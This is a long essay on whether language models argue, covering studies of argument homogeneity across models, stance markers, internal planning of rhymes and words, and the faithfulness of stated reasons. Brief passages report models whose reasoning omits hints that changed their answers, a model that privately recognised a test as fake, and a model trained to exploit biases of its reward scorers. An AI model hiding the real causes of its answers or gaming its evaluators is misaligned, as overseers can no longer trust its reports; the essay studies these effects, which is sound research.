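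In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) also describe ChatGPT's argumentative essays as structurally coherent and logically organised, compared with essays by British university students. Neither result is surprising, because in a text of roughly 500 words the thesis is never more than a few paragraphs away. The robot essays are notably alike. They present the same core arguments in the same order, and many begin with a variant of "As populations age worldwide".

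### The same argument from five models

ChatGPT wrote all of those essays, so their similarity might be specific to that product. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same similarity in models from five companies: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7.

The human responses used for comparison were 1,039 from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate (median length 352 words) and 448 from 61 forums in the *Boston Review* (median 1,150 words). Questions whose answers change quickly with events were left out. The models wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three conditions. In the first, they received only the question. In the second, they were asked for a set of essays as different from each other as possible. In the third, they received one human contributor's main argument, anonymised biography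 and tone, and wrote from that person's perspective.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then extracted one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from each essay. In the paper, a main argument is the overall claim that an essay defends, so it is closer to a standpoint than to a set of premises with a conclusion. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human-written essays and found that all 30 main arguments were right and that all 134 sub-arguments were in the essays. Next, Gemini compared every pair of main arguments within a debate and labelled them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. Gemini agreed with each of two human annotators in 93 of 100 cases about whether a pair matched.

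An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Large groups give more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of fixed size. Suppose a group holds $n$ arguments, and $d$ of them match the argument in question. In a sample of $m$ arguments that includes it, the probability that none of the others matches is

$$\frac{n-1-d}{n-1}\times\frac{n-2-d}{n-2}\times\dots\times\frac{n-m+1-d}{n-m+1}$$

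Each factor is the chance that the next argument drawn does not match, given that no earlier one did. In a debate with nine writers and a sample of five, an argument that no one else makes scores 1. If one other writer makes it, it scores 0.5, because half the time that writer is not among the other four sampled. If two others make it, it scores 0.21. The unique rate is the average of these scores.

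| | Newspaper debates: humans | Newspaper debates: models | *Boston Review*: humans | *Boston Review*: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments that are unique, among essays with a shared main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Support followed by more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support followed by a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

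The model columns come from the first condition, in which the model received only the question. A debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness illustrates the first row. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Of the other seven, one said that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and another wrote about the religious meaning of purification.

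The selection of answers probably widens the gap between models and human writers behind the 3.4 per cent figure, though it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it. Each model answered each newspaper question as many times as there were human writers, but Kim and colleagues then chose one representative main argument per model. They therefore compared five typical answers with the individual answers of human writers, leaving out the occasional unusual essay by a model. The human writers may also be more varied than most, because editors invited or commissioned them to contribute to a debate and presumably wanted differing views.

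The result for sub-arguments is better evidence about structure, because it holds the thesis roughly constant. In sixteen newspaper debates, at least three humans and all five models defended the same main argument. The humans often supported it with different reasons, while the models mostly gave the same ones. The percentages depend on what counts as a match. If only equivalent sub-arguments count as matches, 94.9 per cent of the humans' sub-arguments and 60.6 per cent of the models' are unique. The gap remains about as wide on this stricter count, but most of the models' reasons are unique too.

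Human writers also gave more specific reasons. They cited Hurricane Sandy, or proposed bicycle lanes separated from cars by a physical barrier. The models' texts relied more often on unnamed research or general concepts such as externalities. In the congestion case, a writer could be specific by naming the bus route that a hospital's night cleaners would need, or general by calling for "equitable access to transport". Both can support a conclusion, but an opponent has something definite to check only if the writer names the route.

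Essays on opposite sides of a question sometimes gave the same reasons. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong and opposite stances in 26 yes-or-no debates, using essays from the condition that asked for variety. On average, 12.7 per cent of the sub-arguments in a pair of opposed model essays matched, compared with 6.5 per cent for a pair of opposed human essays. One model essay argued for applying Western child labour standards in developing countries and another argued against it, but both claimed that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work. The first used the claim to call for money for schools and families alongside a ban, and the second used it to reject the ban. Using the same claim to support opposite conclusions is not a mistake, and Hitchcock's triples allow for it.

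For the last two rows of the table, Gemini labelled the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession or proposal. Model essays were more likely to open with a thesis, move into support and end with a proposal. Human writers more often followed one paragraph of support with another, and mixed in more explanation and the occasional story. These labels are less reliable than the matching of arguments. Gemini gave exactly the right set of roles to only 51.3 per cent of paragraphs in a test set of 83, and two human annotators agreed on only 54.2 per cent. But the pattern is the same in both collections, and it fits the six-paragraph plan that Raffini and colleagues found. Model essays have the parts of an argument, but they develop the support less before reaching a proposal.

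Asking for variety helped some models much more than others. The share of unique main arguments within one model's set of essays ranged from 45 per cent for GPT to 82 per cent for Gemini, compared with 61.9 per cent for humans. But a typical model found only about half of the distinct human main arguments. The five models together found 98.1 per cent of those that several people had made, and 67.8 per cent of those that only one person had made. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of four human writers proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowds and pay for repairs. None of the models proposed this. All five recommended putting preservation first through restricted access and reservations, which none of the humans had argued for.

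A model given a person's main argument, biography and tone still repeated its supporting reasons more than people did. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a thesis, 18.4 per cent of its supporting reasons were unique, less than half the human rate.

### Is the point of view missing or shared?

The models' typical answers coincide, so something favours one answer over the rest. The answers of a writer with no leaning, who picked at random each time, would vary across the possible positions. If five people gave the same answer to a question, nobody would infer that they had no opinion, and the models' agreement likewise doesn't show that they have no views of their own.

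The common element could be a shared position on the question or a shared way of handling any contested question. A writer can grant the benefits, warn about the costs and recommend moderation without deciding anything about the subject. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, the main argument extracted from each model's essay begins with "While". Each of the five arguments pairs credit to the technology industry for modernising government services with a warning that the industry threatens democratic accountability or independent regulation. The answers about cleanliness have much the same structure.

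A habit of moderation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models usually took a strong stance on questions with two clear sides. They did so in 63.4 per cent of their essays, compared with 76.1 per cent of the humans'. Gemini assigned these labels too, and it agreed with a human labeller on only 14 of 20 essays, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Rewording the questions would help separate the two explanations. Someone who thinks that Americans wash too much should still think so when asked whether they wash too little, whereas a writer who always looks for the middle would find a new middle for the new question. Kim and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, and their headline figure compares models with each other, not one model's answers over time. Their results are therefore consistent with a shared point of view but don't establish one. The share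 of essays supporting the proposition fell from 56.1 to 49.6 per cent when the prompt asked for variety, but this also tells us little, because a person with firm opinions would write for both sides too if asked for a varied set.

Either kind of convergence could come from overlapping training text or from post-training. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays whose main argument others had also made, and the preference was clear in every case but one. If the evaluators used in post-training are similar, they would push models towards common arguments. This is a conjecture, because nobody has shown that these evaluators shaped the five models.

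Memorisation is a less likely cause of the gap. The published debates could have been in the training data, but the gap persisted in six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, after Gemini's training data ended. In those forums, 84.0 per cent of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'.

### Words that mark a stance

An essay can keep to one thesis and still leave the reader unsure how firmly its writer holds it. Linguists look for signs of the writer's stance in certain words. Hedges, such as "perhaps" and "may", weaken a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly", strengthen it. Attitude markers, such as "unfortunately", show how the writer feels about it. Much of this research uses Ken Hyland's framework. He treats hedging as a way to be precise and cautious while anticipating objections, according to the summary in *Defensive Writing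 in GPT Models* (2026).

Jiang and Hyland found significantly fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British students, which gave ChatGPT's essays an impersonal, expository tone. In *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (2025), they compared how 145 essays from each group address the reader. Students asked more questions and made more personal asides, while ChatGPT appealed more to shared knowledge. *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*, an overview of this research, draws on five such comparisons by the pair, all with British undergraduates. The findings may not apply to other writers or to newer models.

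They also seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who describe the models' supporting reasons as *more* hedged than the humans'. Part of the explanation may be that the studies used different models and different writers. Another part is that "hedged" has two meanings. Consider two invented sentences:

- A congestion charge would probably hurt shops.
- A congestion charge should balance the needs of commuters, businesses and residents.

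The first sentence takes a side despite its hedge, while the second has no hedge but commits its writer to almost nothing, since supporters and opponents of the charge could both agree with it. Judged by the number of hedging words, the first is more cautious, but only the second fits Kim and colleagues' description of the models as balancing several interests without committing to any specific action.

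Counting hedges and boosters has other problems. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, uses a fixed list of 57 hedges and warns that a hedge inside a quotation counts the same as one in the author's own voice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) doubts its own list of boosters, partly because it includes "so". Each congestion essay has a "So" before its conclusion, where the word marks an inference. Counting it as a booster would treat a step in the argument as a sign of how strongly the writer feels.

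Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, call the ability to convey an effective stance a central aspect of effective argument. That may be true of student essays, where a marker wants to see the student's own judgement. It is less clear that a text needs words that express a stance to be an argument at all. A geometrical proof has no attitude markers, and deleting every "clearly" from a newspaper column leaves its premises and conclusion as they were. Such words add a speaker with a discernible attitude. A user could presumably ask a language model for more of them and get an essay on either side of the question that sounded as if its writer cared.

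### Arguing well and labelling badly

A debate is a better test than an essay of whether the parts of a text respond to each other, because the opponent, rather than the writer, chooses which objections to raise. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 written debates. Ten were between a person and ChatGPT, and 28 were between a person and GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules. The other 13 were between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4, both with the rules. All of these models are now old.

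The rules come from a model of educational debate. A player may assert a claim, ask whether it is true, challenge it by asking why, withdraw it, or demand that the opponent resolve a question. In early trials, GPT-4 Turbo challenged some opponents on every point, so de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and added rules for conceding. At the start of a debate, the model worked out which side the user was on and took the other, so its standpoint depended entirely on the user's. Before each turn, it wrote down what it took to be the opponent's position and strategy, then its own.

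Five professional annotators read the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were models. They extracted the arguments and judged, among other things, whether the debater gave consistent and relevant reasons for each thesis and dealt with counterarguments. In debates between a person and a model, they rated 51 per cent of the model's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31 per cent of the person's. The people were not professional debaters and, unlike the models, had to type under time pressure. But by the annotators' standards, the models often made good arguments.

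De Wynter and Yuan then gave the same annotation task to four other models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models did much worse than the human annotators. They often marked a passage as giving no reasons for its thesis, or as not being an argument at all, even though the human annotators had found reasons in it.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In its basic form,

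$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Suppose that people find reasons in 80 of 100 arguments, and a model answers that all 100 have reasons. They agree 80 per cent of the time, but the model could have managed that without reading anything, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1. De Wynter and Yuan used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses.

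The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.86 with each other on the questions about arguments. De Wynter and Yuan's list of findings describes the models' agreement with people as "near-chance". That is accurate for Phi-3.5, which scored 0.0 on three of the questions, but wrong for GPT-4o, which reached 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and whether they were relevant. The highest average was 0.3, which is poor but above chance. De Wynter and Yuan attribute the better scores to the models' habit of choosing the most common label. But a model that did only that would score zero, as in the example above, so GPT-4o's answers must have depended partly on the arguments.

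They also checked whether each annotator's choice of winner matched the scores that annotator had given. People were consistent 73 per cent of the time and the models 55 per cent on average, with DeepSeek R1 at 35 per cent and Phi-3.5 at 71. Phi-3.5 had agreed least with people on several questions but was almost as consistent with itself as they were, so it is hard to treat agreement and consistency as measures of the same underlying understanding.

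De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models do not understand the debates, and that successful argumentation therefore does not require understanding. They assume that anyone who understands the rules of a debate can apply them when asked to evaluate one. This assumption has some merit. Judging whether a speaker gave any reason for a claim takes little technical knowledge, and if a human debater kept getting it wrong, we would wonder whether they understood the debate.

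The inference has two gaps, however. First, de Wynter and Yuan used different models for debating and for labelling, to avoid bias towards a model's own text, so no model in the study both argued well and labelled badly. Second, a person can have one skill without the other. Many people who argue well at home would need training before they could pick out premises and score them on a three-point scale. The annotators were professionals, and de Wynter and Yuan revised the instructions after a trial round with them. Two of the models often failed to follow the requested output format, which is a fault but has little to do with understanding an argument.

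Newer results weaken the case further. Kim and colleagues had Gemini label the roles of paragraphs. Its labels had a kappa of 0.44 with the agreed human labels, while two people working separately had a kappa of 0.49 with each other. When Gemini judged whether two main arguments match, its kappa with each annotator was 0.86, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.80. These tasks differ from de Wynter and Yuan's, and the researchers had revised Gemini's instructions repeatedly. But if bad labelling is evidence that a model doesn't understand arguments, labelling about as well as people do should be evidence that it does. Someone who accepts only the first inference must have another reason for denying that models understand arguments.

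## Does a model write towards its conclusion, and for the reasons it states?

Readers can't tell from the first congestion essay whether the model wrote the sentence about bus revenue *because* the sentence supports the charge, since that depends on what the model computed beforehand.

Many people think the way models generate text already answers the question. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

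- A model chooses one token at a time.
- Training rewards it only for predicting the next token.
- It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the choice is.
- So it never aims at anything beyond the next token, let alone at a conclusion five paragraphs away.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a view like this and then argues against it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites sceptics who hold that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own.

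A model chooses one token at a time, but we can't infer from this what it computes before each choice. The fixed amount of computation per token limits how much it can plan in a single step. However, later steps use internal states computed at earlier ones, so a plan formed at the end of the user's request could still guide the last paragraph of the response.

The premise about training is misleading, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain. Let $\ell_j$ be the penalty for a poor prediction at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's parameters as used at position $i$. Training adjusts the parameters according to

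$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction made at that position. The terms with $j>i$ adjust it to improve later predictions, which use the states computed at position $i$. Training can therefore reward a computation that only becomes useful forty tokens later, even though it scores one token at a time.

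The argument therefore fails to show that a model cannot write towards a conclusion. Only experiments can show whether models do.

### Preparing for later words

A probe, a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal states, can partly predict tokens that the model has not yet written. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something for later tokens that doesn't help with the present one. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. For example, a model halfway through a sentence about buses must represent the topic to choose its next word, and the same information would help a probe predict "timetable" later in the sentence, even if the model had not prepared for that word.

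To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, leaving out the terms with $j>i$. This training doesn't reward a model for preparing for later tokens, so how much worse a myopic model performs than an ordinary one measures pre-caching. They first used an artificial task in which the model could do a calculation at each position that only later positions needed. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a program that always answered zero. So these networks learn to prepare for later tokens when the task rewards it.

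Preparing for later tokens helped much less on ordinary English. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had an average penalty of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. A model that could see only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier text without any incentive to prepare. The gap between normal and myopic training widened in larger models, but the largest had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

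*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. It found that pre-cached features contributed less than other features to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. This result is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't rule out planning in special cases. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before each output mostly carried information about the next few tokens when models produced text from an artificial grammar. When they solved path-finding problems, it also carried a good deal of information about later tokens.

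### Rhymes chosen before the line

Planning ahead helps when writing a rhyming couplet, because a line that starts badly may have no natural way to reach its rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed couplets. They looked for features, components of the model's internal state that correspond to recognisable concepts.

One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

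This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the text changed with it. But Maar and colleagues point out that it consists of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

Several groups have since run similar tests on open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word or concept has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept ("forward planning"), and it must also cause the model to first write a context that suits it ("backward planning"). A model that represents "Austin" as it reads "The capital of Texas" and then writes "is Austin" has probably met only the first condition, because it would have written "is" anyway.

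The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model must continue with "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", and the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. Models that had succeeded became less likely to write "an" when the researchers switched off the internal features that represent the upcoming noun, so these models do plan, but only one word ahead.

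The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen turned down the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. But the altered wording in the middle of the line did little to make the new rhyme more likely, since the model was about as likely to reach it from the middle of its original line.

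Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and credited them with more planning. To steer a model towards a different rhyme, they took the average difference between its internal states for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the state at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before the rhyme had also changed to suit it, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model, including those with one billion parameters, restored the intended rhyme more often than chance.

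The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One group deleted the first line, so only the second line could contain clues to the rhyme, and even slight preparation was detectable. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme, so the middle of the second line probably added little information about it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where in the text a model keeps its information about the rhyme. They replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although a probe could also find information about the rhyme at the line break in those models. Changing the state at the last word of the first line did switch their rhyme. They seem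 to take the rhyme from that word and make little use of the information at the line break.

### From a line of verse to an essay

If one model chooses "rabbit" and then writes a comparison that leads up to it, models can work towards a later word even though they write one token at a time. But this doesn't show that they work towards the thesis of an essay. A rhyme is a single word in a predictable place, about eight tokens after the line break in Ma and Rui's couplets, while a thesis has no fixed wording and may shape hundreds of tokens. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn a separate planning mechanism for each task where planning helps enough. If they are right, a mechanism for rhyme is little evidence of one for argument.

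Ma and Rui also probed models as they continued ordinary text. Their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Models may still plan what they will say in prose, because the probes had to predict the exact token, and a columnist who knows her conclusion rarely knows what her eighth word from now will be.

Dong and colleagues looked for something closer to a conclusion by probing eight open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any of the response. In one task, the model explained its reasoning and then chose one of several answers, and the probes predicted its answer better than chance. In another task, the model discussed a claim and then agreed or disagreed with it, and the probes predicted better than chance whether its verdict would be right.

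A model may work out the answer to an easy question as it reads without using that answer to choose the words of its explanation, so these models did not necessarily decide first and argue afterwards. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states they probed influence the response at all.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this in another task, continuing a story by introducing an animal. Probes could often predict the animal from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced that state with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The different animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the original stayed. The swap may have missed relevant information stored elsewhere, but the sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", using adjectives that fit many other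 animals.

An essay on request also differs from a couplet because the user supplies the conclusion, which makes planning less necessary. Nobody had mentioned a rabbit to Claude, so it had to come up with the word. A model asked for an essay against the congestion charge can refer back to the request at any point in the essay, much as most of Ma and Rui's models refer back to the rhyme word. If a probe detected "against the charge" in the model's internal state at the end of the request, it would only be detecting what the user wrote.

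The model might plan the order of its points. For example, it might open with cleaners' wages to prepare the reader for the shift workers in the next paragraph, or save the shops for the end. None of these experiments tested for that kind of planning. A good test would start with an open question, such as "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?" Researchers would look for a representation of the verdict before the model gives its first reason, switch it to the opposite verdict, and see whether the model chose different reasons to support the new one. If it did, the essay would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A model that outlines the essay in a reasoning trace may not need a hidden plan.

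### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to look for concepts that a model is using without stating them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they published in July 2026, introduces the "Jacobian lens". For each layer of the network, which is one stage in its computation, the lens uses the average

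$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last internal state, at the same position or a later one, which the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first state would change the second. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts. Applying the result to a particular state gives a list of words that the state tends to make more likely, now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could readily write about, rather than what it is about to write.

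In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the request nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, introduces the idea of a global workspace using the example of thoughts that people can describe and control, such as a plan for where to go shopping.

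These results make hidden aims in prose more plausible, because they suggest that a model can represent a concept without stating it and reason with it. But when the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and had trouble only with more complex internal reasoning. A fluent essay is therefore weak evidence that such representations guided it. The lens also works mainly with concepts that fit in a single token, and a conclusion such as "the city should not introduce a congestion charge" takes several. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete.

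### Where an aim comes from and how long it lasts

If researchers did find a conclusion inside a model that influenced what it wrote, they could still ask where that conclusion came from and what would remove it.

The prompt can set an aim. When the user asks for an essay against the charge, the model may favour reasons against it only because of that request. Asking for the opposite essay reverses the aim, as happened with the two congestion essays.

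Training can also give a model an aim that no user mentions, such as writing clearly. The Anthropic researchers compared a post-trained model with its base model and found traces of such training. They write that the post-trained model's internal representations had taken on the Assistant's "point of view", meaning a character's perspective rather than a settled position on any question. For example, concepts related to safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the researchers began its reply with text that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". In another model, which they had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

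It takes more evidence to show that a system keeps an aim when circumstances change. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments include a small test of this. They supplied the wrong article, so that a model about to write "an accountant" had to continue from "a". The best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, keeping to the same word even though the result was ungrammatical. A more flexible writer would have switched to "a bookkeeper", and the models may have made similar switches in some of the other cases.

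We could insert a paragraph in favour of the charge halfway through an essay against it and let the model continue. If the model returned to the case against, that would show persistence, but the user's request might be what brought it back. A better test would remove or reverse the request. If a model kept slipping in objections to the charge when different users asked, in different words, for essays supporting it, it would be hard to attribute that aim to any one prompt. Without such persistence, a model could still write towards a conclusion, but it would have no attachment to that conclusion beyond the conversation.

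### Did the stated reasons produce the conclusion?

When a user chooses the conclusion of an essay, the model's arguments aren't presented as its reasons for reaching that conclusion. But suppose the user asks, "Should the city introduce a congestion charge, and why?", and the model says no and mentions cleaners' wages. That reason supports the recommendation and also appears to explain why the model made it. Faithfulness tests check whether that explanation is accurate.

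In one type of test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model's answer changes to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the change, and it should appear among the model's stated reasons if those reasons are complete.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks. The models wrote explanations that supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

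Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of planning. They argue that a model which rationalises an answer must be considering that answer before it writes the explanation, which then leads up to it. If they are right, unfaithfulness is a sign that a model can write towards a conclusion. But a hint stays in the prompt, like the request for a congestion essay, and could influence each sentence directly. The explanation would then favour the suggested answer even if the model had not chosen it in advance.

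Other tests change the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, then altered what it had written. If the model gives the same answer however the reasoning is altered, the written reasoning did little to produce that answer.

| What the researchers change | Sign that the stated reasons mattered | What remains uncertain |
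|---|---|---|
| Add a hint to the question | The model mentions the hint when it follows it | A report can omit one cause and still be right about others |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | If it does not, the model may have reached the same reasons internally |
| Insert a mistake | The answer follows from the mistake | If it does not, the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it |
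| Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler | The answers get worse | The reasoning may help without being the whole cause |

The results varied greatly with the task. On three of eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models relied less on written reasoning on most tasks, which makes sense if a capable model can answer an easy question without it. The results suggest that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons can vary from task to task.

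Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. It gave them six types of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both rates are much higher than "almost never", but most of the traces still left out a hint that had changed the answer. Both models are now much less capable than the best available, and newer ones may score differently.

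The table's note about omissions matters because a trace can leave out one cause of an answer and still include others. A user writes, "I've always hated the idea of a congestion charge, but what do you think?" In its trace, the model considers wages, fixed shifts and shops, and it recommends against the charge. Without the user's remark, it would have recommended the charge. The trace is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the remark. But the remark may have made the model search for objections, which then led to the recommendation. If so, cutting the objections from the trace would change the answer, even though the trace doesn't show why the model looked for those reasons and not others.

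The 2026 work on the Jacobian lens also lets researchers compare what a model says with the concepts active inside it. The results are mixed. The lens sometimes showed that a model had recognised a test as fake but didn't say so in its answer. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. Removing those concepts largely undid the improvement.

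So what a model would say about its reasons can be connected to what drives it. But the researchers created this connection through training, and it concerned ethical behaviour. The result doesn't show that a model which cites cleaners' wages was influenced by them.

### People also justify themselves afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When asked directly, nearly all denied that position had made any difference. As in Turpin and colleagues' test, position influenced the choices, but the explanations gave other reasons.

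People can also defend a position that isn't theirs without noticing. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed some of the statements they had responded to. When asked to discuss their answers, many participants didn't notice the change and argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. Most of us would still say that these participants were arguing.

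The comparison with people weakens the objection that a model's argument counts only if its stated reasons produced its conclusion, since much human argument would fail the same test. But the comparison doesn't show that models and people rationalise in the same way. A shopper explaining her choice has already made it, whereas a model often writes its reasons before its answer, so it can rationalise only if something has already settled or biased that answer. Researchers can also test a model in ways they can't test a shopper, such as by deleting half its reasoning and running it again.

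A model can give a sound argument for its answer without accurately reporting how it reached that answer. In an example Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. When it was asked how, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens. But the researchers found that one part of the network had estimated the rough size of the sum, another had computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the two results together gave 95. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

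The explanation is a sound argument that the answer is 95. Anyone can check the steps, and they work whether or not the model used them. The same is true of the reasons in a policy essay. For example, whether a flat fee takes a bigger share of a cleaner's wage depends only on the fee and the wage. None of the accounts of argument compared earlier requires the reasons to have caused the writer's conclusion, and even the sincerity conditions concern only what the speaker believes.

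An explanation of why someone reached a conclusion should also help us predict what would change it. If the model advised against the charge because of cleaners' wages, exempting low earners should at least soften its advice. If it was actually responding to the user's remark that she hated the idea, the exemption may not change its advice. The city would still have to answer the point about wages, even if that wasn't the model's real reason.

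## Does a language model have a point of view, and whose is it?

A user can check the reasons in an answer against the congestion charge, but she can't tell from the answer whether the model opposes congestion charges. The model might answer differently tomorrow, or if she said she was a cyclist. Before looking for its point of view, we need to know what would count as one, because people use the term in at least four senses.

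### Four things called a point of view

A point of view can be the standpoint of one text. Each congestion essay has one, found in its last line. It can also be a position that a speaker holds across occasions, which is what opinion pollsters try to measure. For novelists, it can be the voice of a character. An essay against the charge could be written in the voice of a cleaner who starts work at five, before the first bus, whoever its author is. Finally, it can mean a conscious perspective. In the sense the philosopher Thomas Nagel used in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), a creature has one if there is something it is like to be that creature.

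A bat presumably has a conscious perspective but no position on road pricing. A political party can hold a position for decades, although only its members are conscious.

Arguing for something requires a standpoint, since otherwise the premises would have nothing to support. It is harder to claim that arguing also requires holding that position across occasions. A student assigned the opposing side in a debating competition may argue for it for half an hour and never defend it again. Arguing also doesn't require a character's voice, since the essay against the charge is an argument written without one.

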